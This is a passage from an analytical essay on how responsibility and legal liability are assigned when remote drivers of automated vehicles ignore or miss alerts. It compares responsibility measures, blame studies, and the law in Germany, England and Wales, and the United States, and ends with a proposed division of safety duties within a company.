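The score measures how independent the driver's actions are of the alert, not skill or fault. A driver who ignores every alert and brakes at random in 12.5% of situations scores 1, the maximum. A driver who does the opposite of what every alert indicates scores 0, because the alert still predicts the action perfectly. A driver who never brakes has no score, because the formula divides zero by zero.

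The responsibility score can also be low when the alert has no influence. Suppose danger occurs in 10% of situations, and the driver and the software each respond to 95% of dangers and to 1% of safe situations, but the alerts are muted. The driver still scores only 0.33, because the driver and the software respond to the same dangers. Douer and Meyer define the score as the person's unique contribution, so a low value makes some sense when the software would have detected the danger anyway. But the alerts caused none of this driver's braking. To measure their influence, a company would have to compare the driver's behaviour with the alerts on and off.

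The model also leaves out time, so an operator who must approve an action may get the same score as one who can only veto it, if both have the same information and make the same choices. In remote driving, the car may lose most of its speed before an operator can veto emergency braking.

Finally, the score is an average over many situations, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge. Driver A's score of 0.61 doesn't mean the driver is 61% responsible for a particular crash. The dairy operator scores zero because obeying the alert is the best policy overall, but that average may not fit the unusual case of a tank filled half an hour earlier.

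An older measure does apply to single events. It gives a person a responsibility of 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action made the difference. If a car passes a school bus because one assistant answers "No", and "Yes" would have stopped it, N is 0 and the assistant scores 1. If the car needs "No" from two of three assistants and all three give it, each assistant's answer would matter only if one of the others had changed, so N is 1 and each scores 1/2.

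These scores don't have to add up to 1. If a rule in the software would also have kept the car stopped, the person who left out that rule could score 1 as well. This is sensible, because one person's mistake doesn't cancel another's.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes a measure that compares an action with an alternative and accounts for what each party could know. That makes it closer to what an investigator needs, because an operator looking at a frozen picture of an empty road has no reason to brake. But the investigator must also estimate how likely the harm would have been if the person had acted differently, which may be hard after a crash.

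Douer and Meyer's score is more useful before a system goes into service. If the predicted score is near zero, the company shouldn't count on the operator as an independent safeguard.

### Should responsibility follow control and knowledge?

A person can cause an outcome without deserving blame for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that being "in the loop" doesn't guarantee control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on affects what happens, but may have too little information to make a real decision.

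One account of meaningful control has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons of the people who design or use it. For example, a car might stop for a school bus, then drive on after a remote operator gives it a wrong answer, even though children are still boarding. That car is not responding to the reason for stopping.

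Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who can understand what the system can do and understands that others may justly hold them responsible. That person may have made the important decision long before the accident. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving.

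Suppose a manager raises the threshold for pedestrian alerts because drivers are complaining about false alarms. The manager knows that the system will miss more pedestrians but doesn't tell the drivers. A driver who relies on the alerts then hits a pedestrian the system missed. On this view, the manager is at least partly responsible, because they knew about the risk and could have reduced it.

Control and knowledge are often divided between people. An engineer may know the detector's limits but assume that the driver will catch what it misses, while the driver accepts responsibility for the car but overestimates the detector. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recognise that nobody may then meet the tracing condition. In that case, their account shows what was wrong with the arrangement, but not who should answer for the crash.

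Another objection is that people could avoid responsibility by staying ignorant. The tracing condition partly prevents this because it covers people who were in a position to understand the system, even if they didn't bother to. A manager can't escape responsibility by leaving the test results unread. Control and knowledge are a good starting point because investigators can often find out who could change the settings and who had access to the results.

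### Operators who absorb the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often blame the operator for failures that the operator could barely control. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

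One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. A valve had also jammed open, and managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks later, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline attributed the accident mainly to human error.

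Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose until the plane stalled. At very steep angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again, making the correct action seem wrong. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, although the French investigators had also identified problems with training and the feedback from the aircraft.

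Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses because of a software error, while its display indicated that it hadn't delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. A company that publicly blames an operator on the day of a crash does so before any inquiry has determined who was at fault.

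The main weakness of the moral crumple zone idea is that operators sometimes deserve blame. The safety driver in the Tempe crash, for example, was not watching the road, and Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. To call someone a moral crumple zone, we need separate evidence that the blame exceeds the control they had, because otherwise the label would fit any operator who was blamed.

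### Experiments on blaming drivers and cars

Awad, Levine and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could intervene, and each was either a human or a machine.

When only one of the drivers made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

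*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the research, reports an average blame score of about 76 for the machine in a fully autonomous car. The score was significantly lower when a human shared control. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so perceived ability did not explain the difference in cases where the secondary driver failed to intervene. Participants also assigned some blame to people in fully autonomous cars who had no part in the driving.

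Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix dangerous systems, so safety rules may have to come from legislation. The concern is reasonable, but real jurors hear far more evidence than participants who read a short story. The experiments also didn't include a remote operator. An operator who ignores a correct alert might receive even more blame than the drivers in these stories, because the software would seem to have worked correctly.

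A later study found that people can also be harsher on machines. In the first experiment of *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), 198 participants blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for mistakes in both simple and complex situations. They also assigned more blame for mistakes in simple situations than in novel or complex ones.

This study compared human drivers with machine drivers instead of looking at how people divide blame when the two share control, so it isn't a replication of the 2020 result. Both results could be true. People may judge a machine harshly when it drives alone but shift blame to a human who could have stepped in, as a remote operator often could.

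### When nobody seems to fit the blame

In 2004, Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that arises when a machine learns its behaviour from data and neither its makers nor its users can predict what it will do. For example, a detector may fail to recognise a child in an unusual costume, even though its engineers tested it carefully and the operator had no reason to expect the failure. It seems unfair to blame the engineers or the operator, and blaming the software achieves nothing.

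However, a company can often predict how many mistakes a system will make even if it can't predict each one. The detector in the earlier Vay example misses 18 of 183 errors, so a company using it knows that about one in ten will go undetected. Whoever decides whether that rate is acceptable, and whether to reduce the harm with automatic braking or a slower speed, can fairly be held responsible for the decision.

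This narrows the gap but doesn't close it. A company may have tested thoroughly, chosen a sensible threshold and added automatic braking, and still have a crash that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. There may then be nobody to blame, as when a well-maintained tyre bursts. The victim may still need compensation, which can be paid without finding anyone at fault.

### Duties that come with the job

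Another view is that operators take on responsibility when they accept the job. One model is a US aviation rule, cited by Elish, that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft, even though the autopilot does much of the flying. One advantage is that somebody always has a clear reason to stay alert. If remote drivers expected the software to be blamed whenever it failed, some might watch the road less carefully.

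An operator's duties can begin before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the view that pilots should check, or have someone else check, that their working environment will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who later can't avoid a collision may be responsible for it because they skipped this check. A remote driver could similarly check at the start of a shift that the alerts are audible, the picture is up to date and the brakes respond.

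An operator can accept a job without having the power to do it well. A remote driver can check that an alarm makes a sound but not how many pedestrians the detector misses. A remote assistant can't reduce the number of cars in the queue. Douer and Meyer mention a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which a person must answer for a result without the authority to control it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designers must make it reasonably easy for operators to check the system.

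It is therefore fair to hold operators responsible for duties they were able to carry out, such as putting their phones away, reporting a broken alarm and responding to alerts that deserve a response. The company is still responsible for its own duties, even when operators accept theirs.

### Was it wrong to ignore the alert?

An investigator can judge an ignored alert by asking four questions.

| Question | Evidence to check | If the answer is no |
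|---|---|---|
| Was it noticeable? | Recordings of the screens and sounds, the volume setting, other alarms at that moment | Examine the station's design, and whether the operator had turned the sound down |
| Was it credible, given its history? | How often this type of alert had recently been right for this operator | Examine who set the threshold and who reviewed the false alarms |
| Did it come in time? | The time to collision when it reached the desk, the delay and a realistic reaction time | Examine the detector, the network and the permitted speed |
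| Was it actionable? | What the alert conveyed and whether the operator could control the brakes | Examine the alert's design and who had control |

An alert can be credible even if most alerts of its kind are false. The driver should usually brake for a pedestrian alert that unreliable, but an equally unreliable lane alert at walking pace may deserve only a glance.

An alert can also come too late to prevent a crash but early enough to make it less severe. Suppose a car is travelling at 35 mph, the total delay is 0.3 s and the driver reacts in 1.5 s. If the alert comes at a time to collision of 2.6 s, the driver can't stop in time, but braking at 6 m/s² would reduce the impact speed to about 22 mph. A driver who ignored the alert could therefore still make the injuries much worse.

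An alert is actionable only if the operator knows what to do and can do it. A general alarm without a direction may be useless when several hazards are on the screen. The stall warning on Flight 447 was noticeable but hard to act on because it returned when the pilots responded correctly.

Whether an alert came in time can depend on how many earlier alerts were false. Suppose a loud pedestrian alert sounds 3.5 s before a collision, and the driver checks the screen before braking. With a 1.5 s reaction time, the driver needs 3.1 s to stop, so the alert seems to have come in time. But only two of the last 30 pedestrian alerts were real. If false alarms slow this driver by 1.28 s, as they slowed the students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the driver needs about 4.4 s to stop, and the alert came too late.

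The investigator should compare the driver's response to an alert with the reaction times of drivers who have worked with that alert, including its false alarms. Otherwise, the company could blame the driver for hesitation that its own false alarms caused. If a driver was watching a film when the alert sounded, and the alert came too late, the driver isn't at fault for failing to respond to it but is still at fault for not watching the road.

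## Assigning legal duties and liability

When an investigator finds that an alert came too late or that a manager raised its threshold, the law of the place where the vehicle was driving decides who pays and who can be punished. Germany has a detailed regulation on remote driving. England and Wales have detailed advice that isn't yet law, and the United States has a mixture of state laws, lawsuits and pending federal bills. A company choosing where to operate needs to know who counts as the driver, who pays the victim, who faces punishment, and what happens when an alert or the link fails.

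### Germany: the keeper pays

The Bundesministerium für Verkehr regulation took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of November 2030. It treats the remote driver as the vehicle's driver while they are controlling it or have to control it. A remote driver who leaves the desk during a trip is therefore still legally the driver. The wording is less clear about a lost connection, since nobody can steer a car that isn't receiving commands.

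The company that runs the vehicle usually pays the victim. German traffic law makes a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries the vehicle causes, even if nobody made a mistake. This liability is capped, and a victim who wants more has to prove fault. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary event from outside. A detector that reacts late wouldn't count, and an ordinary network dropout probably wouldn't either. The driver is also liable unless they can show they weren't at fault. The vehicle's insurance has to cover both the keeper and the remote driver, so a victim rarely needs to find out whether the person or the equipment failed.

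German criminal law applies only to individuals, although authorities can fine a company for its managers' offences. A remote driver who negligently kills someone could face prosecution, and so could a manager whose own negligence caused the death. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves each vehicle and must revoke that approval if remote driving could impair road safety.

The keeper carries most of the other duties too. Remote drivers must be the keeper's own employees, be located in Germany, be at least 21 and have held a licence for three years. They may drive only one vehicle at a time. The keeper must train them, including on the causes and effects of delay, and regularly check how well they drive. Bird & Bird's *Germany*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the employment rule prevents private owners from hiring an outside company to drive their cars remotely. It also reports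 that many commenters on the draft wanted the operator of the remote-driving technology to carry these duties instead.

Their argument has some force, because a car-sharing firm may have bought its stations and detection software from a supplier and know little about how often the software misses a pedestrian. But the victim benefits from having one obvious party to claim from, and the firm can try to recover the money from the supplier. Bird & Bird expect further debate about how to distribute liability for technical failures. They also note that some ordinary duties, such as putting out a warning triangle or waiting at the scene of an accident, make little sense for a driver in a control room.

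### The technical rules in Germany

Annex 1 of the regulation covers the vehicle and the station, and Annex 3 covers recording.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Speed | At most 80 km/h |
| Delay | Video and commands together within 0.2 s, unless the company takes extra measures |
| Warnings from driver assistance | Within 0.2 s from the vehicle to the station |
| Emergency braking | Required on every vehicle, to the normal approval standard or an equivalent |
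| Lane-keeping assistance | Required only on motorways |
| Lost link | The vehicle must detect the loss and reach a minimal risk condition by itself, without endangering others |
| Failed vehicle component | The system must tell the driver at once, or the vehicle must stop |
| Driver's attention | The station must monitor it and warn an inattentive driver, and the vehicle must stop if the driver doesn't respond |
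| Recording | From 10 s before to 10 s after a crash, near-crash, fault or similar event |

If the video is late, the company can keep driving at a lower speed, but the rule for warnings has no such alternative. However, the 0.2 s limit on warnings starts only when the vehicle sends one, so a detector that takes two seconds to recognise a pedestrian can still comply if its message then arrives in time.

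The annex requires lane-keeping assistance, not the lane departure warning that Bird & Bird describe, and only for vehicles that use motorways. A car that stays off motorways needs only the lane system that its ordinary approval requires, which may be inactive below 65 km/h. The annex does not specifically require an alert for the slow turns in which Vay's trainees left their lane.

The required data include the vehicle's speed and acceleration, the commands it received, the delay, and any emergency braking. Leaving the lane because of delay is one of the events that trigger a recording. The company must send the event data to the Federal Motor Transport Authority immediately, and injured people can demand the data they need for a claim. But the required data don't include video or a recording of the driver's screens. They would show that the car braked by itself, but might not show whether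 the driver had received a pedestrian alert. A company that wants to be able to establish whether the driver received one has to record more than the law requires.

Because the regulation is a trial, the keeper must also arrange independent research into the effects on traffic and on the remote drivers, and into whether the rules are suitable. Interim reports are due every year, and a final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration. Final reports for cars registered after November 2027 will be due after the regulation has expired, so the evidence for a permanent law will have to come mostly from the earliest vehicles.

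### England and Wales: a defence for the driver

In England and Wales, no law clearly permits or prohibits remote driving. A 1986 regulation requires drivers to control the vehicle properly and see everything ahead, which is hard to apply to someone looking at screens. *Remote Driving* (2023), by the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law there, recommends a new system in which a licensed organisation is responsible for most of what the driver can't control.

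The proposed definition of a driver covers anyone who steers, brakes or accelerates, and anyone who watches the vehicle in order to intervene immediately if safety requires it. A person who monitors a dozen vehicles and has a button to stop them could therefore be the driver of all of them. In its summary of the advice, the Law Commission says that an operator who tells a car to pull over isn't driving if the car finds its own way to the kerb, but is driving if the command makes the car brake in its lane.

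The distinction between drivers and assistants matters mainly in criminal law, where drivers face far more serious charges. A driver can go to prison for causing death by dangerous driving. To convict an assistant of gross negligence manslaughter, the prosecution has to prove exceptionally bad conduct and an obvious risk of death. Assistants can also face charges under health and safety law, but prosecutors rarely use it against employees when the employer is mainly responsible.

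To make liability fairer, the Law Commission proposes a new defence for remote drivers who work for a licensed organisation. A driver would not be guilty of a driving offence if a competent and careful remote driver in the same circumstances would not have known about the problem or would not have avoided the offence. Those circumstances would include a poor signal or a badly designed workstation. The accused driver would have to produce some evidence for the defence, and the prosecution would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

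An alert can weaken this defence. In one of the Law Commission's examples, other employees have failed to secure a vehicle's load. A driver who had no way of knowing this has a defence. But if the screen showed a clear alert, the court has to consider how a careful driver would have responded, and a driver who should have stopped but drove on would be guilty.

Because each displayed alert is evidence that the driver knew about a hazard, a company could be tempted to display every alert it can. The "competent and careful" test offers the driver some protection, since even a careful driver may overlook one message among dozens. But a court would have to decide how many false alarms make it reasonable for such a driver to doubt the next alert. Records of how often each type of alert was right would be important evidence for the driver.

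The Law Commission also considers a case in which the link fails while a car is rounding a left-hand bend. The car's software takes it over the white line, the link returns, and another vehicle hits it before the driver can steer back. The driver appears to be guilty of dangerous driving but may have had no chance to prevent the crash. The proposed defence would cover this case. The regulator would then investigate the organisation and could fine it or suspend its licence, which partly addresses the concern that excusing drivers would lower safety standards.

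The organisation's insurer would pay for any damage the vehicle caused, whether a person or software was driving it or control was passing between them. The victim would not have to prove who was at fault. Compensation for injuries would be unlimited, but a victim who was partly to blame would receive less. The insurance would also cover a vehicle that a hacker had taken over. After paying, the insurer could claim from a supplier whose equipment had failed. The Law Commission sees little point in the insurer suing the organisation that pays its premiums, and suggests raising the premiums instead.

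To get a licence, organisations would have to describe their alerts in a safety case, a document explaining why the service is safe enough. They would also have to keep basic data for at least 39 months. The Law Commission doesn't settle how many seconds of driving to record, but it cites a US study which found that understanding 90% of crashes would require data from the 20 seconds before impact. An expert group recommended 30 seconds for automated systems, while the German rule requires only ten.

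### What the British government has done

The Law Commission's *Remote driving* page still lists the government's decision on the Commission's advice as outstanding. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers part of the subject by allowing the government to license operators of vehicles that drive themselves with nobody in charge on board. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) says these licences could also cover remote driving that supports a self-driving feature, such as moving a broken-down robotaxi to the roadside. A service like Vay's, which delivers ordinary cars, would probably fall outside the Act.

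The same document includes a request for evidence on how many vehicles one assistant should support, how long remote operators should work and how to assess control centre equipment. It also states that assistance tasks "should not be safety critical", which is hard to reconcile with the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

The request for evidence closed in March 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the government had not responded by late July, although permits for self-driving passenger services became available in May. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the Act's detailed rules.

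For now, anyone injured by a remotely driven car in England generally has to prove negligence, and the courts judge the remote driver by the same standard as ordinary drivers. That standard allows for emergencies. The Law Commission cites the case of a motorist whose lights failed on a motorway. He pulled onto the hard shoulder and hit an unlit vehicle there, and an appeal court quashed his conviction for careless driving. A remote driver whose screen went blank could make a similar argument, but might not win.

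### The United States: state laws and lawsuits

US states decide who counts as the driver of an automated vehicle, and their laws differ. In Florida, the automated driving system is the operator while engaged. In Texas, the system's owner counts as the operator for purposes of traffic law. So in a case like the one in Austin, Waymo could be legally responsible for passing the school bus even though an employee in Michigan gave the wrong answer.

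These laws don't clearly cover a person who steers from a desk. But many states define a driver as someone who drives or has actual physical control of a vehicle, which probably includes a remote driver. Responsibility is harder to assign when a remote operator takes over a robotaxi. When Tesla reported crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving, it listed its automated system as engaged. Under a law like the one in Texas, that classification could affect whether the operator or the company is responsible for a traffic offence.

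Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice goes to the company, so police don't have to find out which remote assistant was on duty. The same legislation requires companies to give emergency services a way to speak to a remote human operator.

Most victims seek compensation through the courts. An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so a victim can sue the company over a remote driver's mistake. The company can also be negligent itself, for example if it gave the driver too little training or kept using an alert it knew came late. In most states, a pedestrian who was partly at fault receives less money, and in a few they may receive nothing.

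The victim may also have a product liability claim against whoever made the alert system. In US law, a "failure to warn" usually means that the maker didn't tell users about the product's dangers, for example that a detector works badly at night. An alert that sounds too late is more likely to be a design defect. The victim often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm, such as a detector in the vehicle instead of the control room. If the company wrote the software for its own use and never sold it, a court might decide that product liability doesn't apply, and the victim would then have to rely on negligence.

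Prosecutors can charge the driver, the company or both, but in the Tempe case they charged only the safety driver. Companies are more exposed to punitive damages, which a jury can add to compensation when a defendant knowingly ignored a serious danger. For example, a jury could award large punitive damages if a manager wrote a message accepting late pedestrian alerts to avoid slowing the fleet.

### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

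Congress has not replaced this mixture of state laws. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) says the SELF DRIVE Act would set national safety standards, override state laws on automated vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels. The panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, voted against it but still expected the two parties to reach an agreement.

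That vote only moved the bill from a subcommittee to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, according to CongressDocket. PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood* listed it as still in committee in August. A separate transport bill has wider support, and a House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May (Holland & Knight, 2026), but it covers automated trucks and other commercial vehicles. National vehicle standards wouldn't by themselves settle who compensates an injured pedestrian, so a company can't postpone its insurance and record-keeping until Congress acts.

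### The same late alert under each law

Suppose a remotely driven car is travelling at 35 mph when a pedestrian walks into its path. The urgent alert should sound at a time to collision of 3.1 s but sounds 0.8 s late, at 2.3 s. The driver reacts in one second, the total delay adds another 0.3 s, and the car then brakes at 6 m/s². With a timely alert, the car would have stopped about 8 m before the pedestrian. Because the alert was late, the car hits the pedestrian at about 17 mph. The car's emergency braking uses a separate sensor and doesn't react.

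| | Germany | England and Wales today | England and Wales under the advice | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is the driver?** | The remote driver | Probably the remote driver | The remote driver | Probably the remote driver, depending on the state |
| **Who pays the victim?** | The keeper, through its insurer, without proof of fault | The driver's employer, through its insurer, if someone was negligent | The organisation's insurer, without proof of fault | The employer if someone was negligent, or the maker if the alert was defective |
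| **Who can be punished?** | The driver or a manager, if negligent | The driver, by the ordinary standard, and the company for some offences | The company, and the driver only if the new defence fails | The driver or the company under state law |
| **What follows from the late alert?** | The authority can investigate and withdraw approval | The cause becomes evidence in court | The regulator investigates the organisation | The cause becomes evidence, and a defect may lead to a recall |

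In Germany, the cause of the delay affects the company more than the victim. If the message spent the extra 0.8 s on the network, the company broke the 0.2 s limit. If the detector was slow and the message then arrived promptly, the company didn't break the limit, but it would still pay. The authority would also want to know why the emergency braking failed, because it should have started when the car was about 1.5 s away, before the driver's own braking took effect at 1.0 s.

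Under the Law Commission's proposals, a remote driver who hit a pedestrian after a late alert would have a good defence if the pedestrian was hard to see on the screen, because a careful driver with the same picture and alert would also have hit them. Reacting promptly to the alert wouldn't help the driver much if the pedestrian had been clearly visible for several seconds, since a driver has to watch the road whether or not an alert sounds. The same is true in Germany and the United States.

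If nobody was careless, the pedestrian's position is weakest in the United States and in England today. It would be hard to show that a driver who braked at once was negligent, so the claim would have to focus on the company or its supplier. The pedestrian's lawyers would need the alert's logs, the test results and an expert to explain them. If the company had tested the detector properly and this was a rare failure, the claim might fail. In Germany, or under the Law Commission's proposals, the pedestrian would receive compensation.

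A strong reason to prefer no-fault compensation for remote driving is that the company has the records and chose the alert settings, whereas an injured pedestrian lacks the records and had no influence over the settings. A company whose insurer always pays may take less care, but premiums that rise after crashes and a regulator that can withdraw the company's licence both reduce this problem.

### Dividing the duties within a company

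The law usually places duties on "the keeper" or "the operator", which may be a company with hundreds of employees. Unless the company makes a named person responsible for each decision, a remote driver may be the only individual whose part in a crash is easy to identify. The table shows a suggested division of duties for a company with its own control room. No country's law prescribes this exact division.

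| Duty | Who holds it | Limits and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Set alert thresholds and automatic braking | Head of safety | Needs test results and a written reason. Drivers learn of the change before it takes effect |
| Silence an alert that is sounding | Remote driver | Lasts only for that event, and the system logs it. Nobody can silence an urgent pedestrian alert |
| Switch off a type of alert | Head of safety, or a deputy on call | Ends automatically after a set time. Vehicles drive more slowly or avoid certain roads until it returns |
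| Review false alarms and missed dangers | Two reviewers outside the operations team | They also watch random driving without alerts, and report to the head of safety |
| Check the picture, alerts and brakes before a shift | Remote driver | The company supplies a test that takes a few minutes and pays for the time |
| Stop one vehicle | The remote driver or assistant handling it | Needs no permission |
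| Stop the whole service | Duty manager, or the head of safety | Only the head of safety can restart it |
| Preserve records after an incident | Named records manager | Operations staff can't edit or delete them |
| Report to regulators and insurers | Head of safety, with a lawyer | Includes serious near-misses as well as crashes |
| Provide enough staff, time and money | Chief executive | Receives the reviewers' findings unedited |

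The operations manager doesn't set the alert thresholds because hearing complaints about false alarms and having to keep the cars moving both give that person reasons to make the alerts less sensitive. The operations manager should be able to request a change, but the head of safety should see how many real dangers the new setting would miss before approving it.

In Germany, changing an alert threshold may also need official approval. The keeper has to report changes to the remote-driving system, and the vehicle can't return to public roads until the Federal Motor Transport Authority agrees. The regulation doesn't specify whether a new threshold counts as such a change. A company that expects to adjust its thresholds often should ask the authority about this before it starts, and might seek approval for a tested range instead of a single value.

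The duty manager needs clear criteria for stopping the service, because an instruction to use good judgement is hard to follow when every stopped car costs money. For example, the rule could require a stop if pedestrian alerts fail on more than one vehicle, if delay stays above the limit across an area, or if nobody can explain a crash. Vehicles should end their trips at safe places nearby, since halting all at once in traffic would create new dangers. The duty manager must also be able to stop the service at any hour without first reaching someone more senior.

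Responsibility is harder to divide when outside suppliers are involved. A contractor may run the control room, and another firm may supply the detection software and be able to change it overnight. The Department for Transport expects a licensed operator to keep the ultimate legal responsibility even when it contracts out remote operations. The contract should therefore require the supplier to announce updates in advance, keep compatible records and hand them over after a crash. The head of safety also needs the power to refuse an update until the company has retested the alerts.

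Written reviews can give a victim's lawyer useful evidence, especially if a reviewer reported late alerts and nobody responded. But having no reviews is also hard to defend, because it suggests that the company never checked whether its alerts worked. Each finding should have a named person who must respond by a set date and record the reason if they decide to change nothing.
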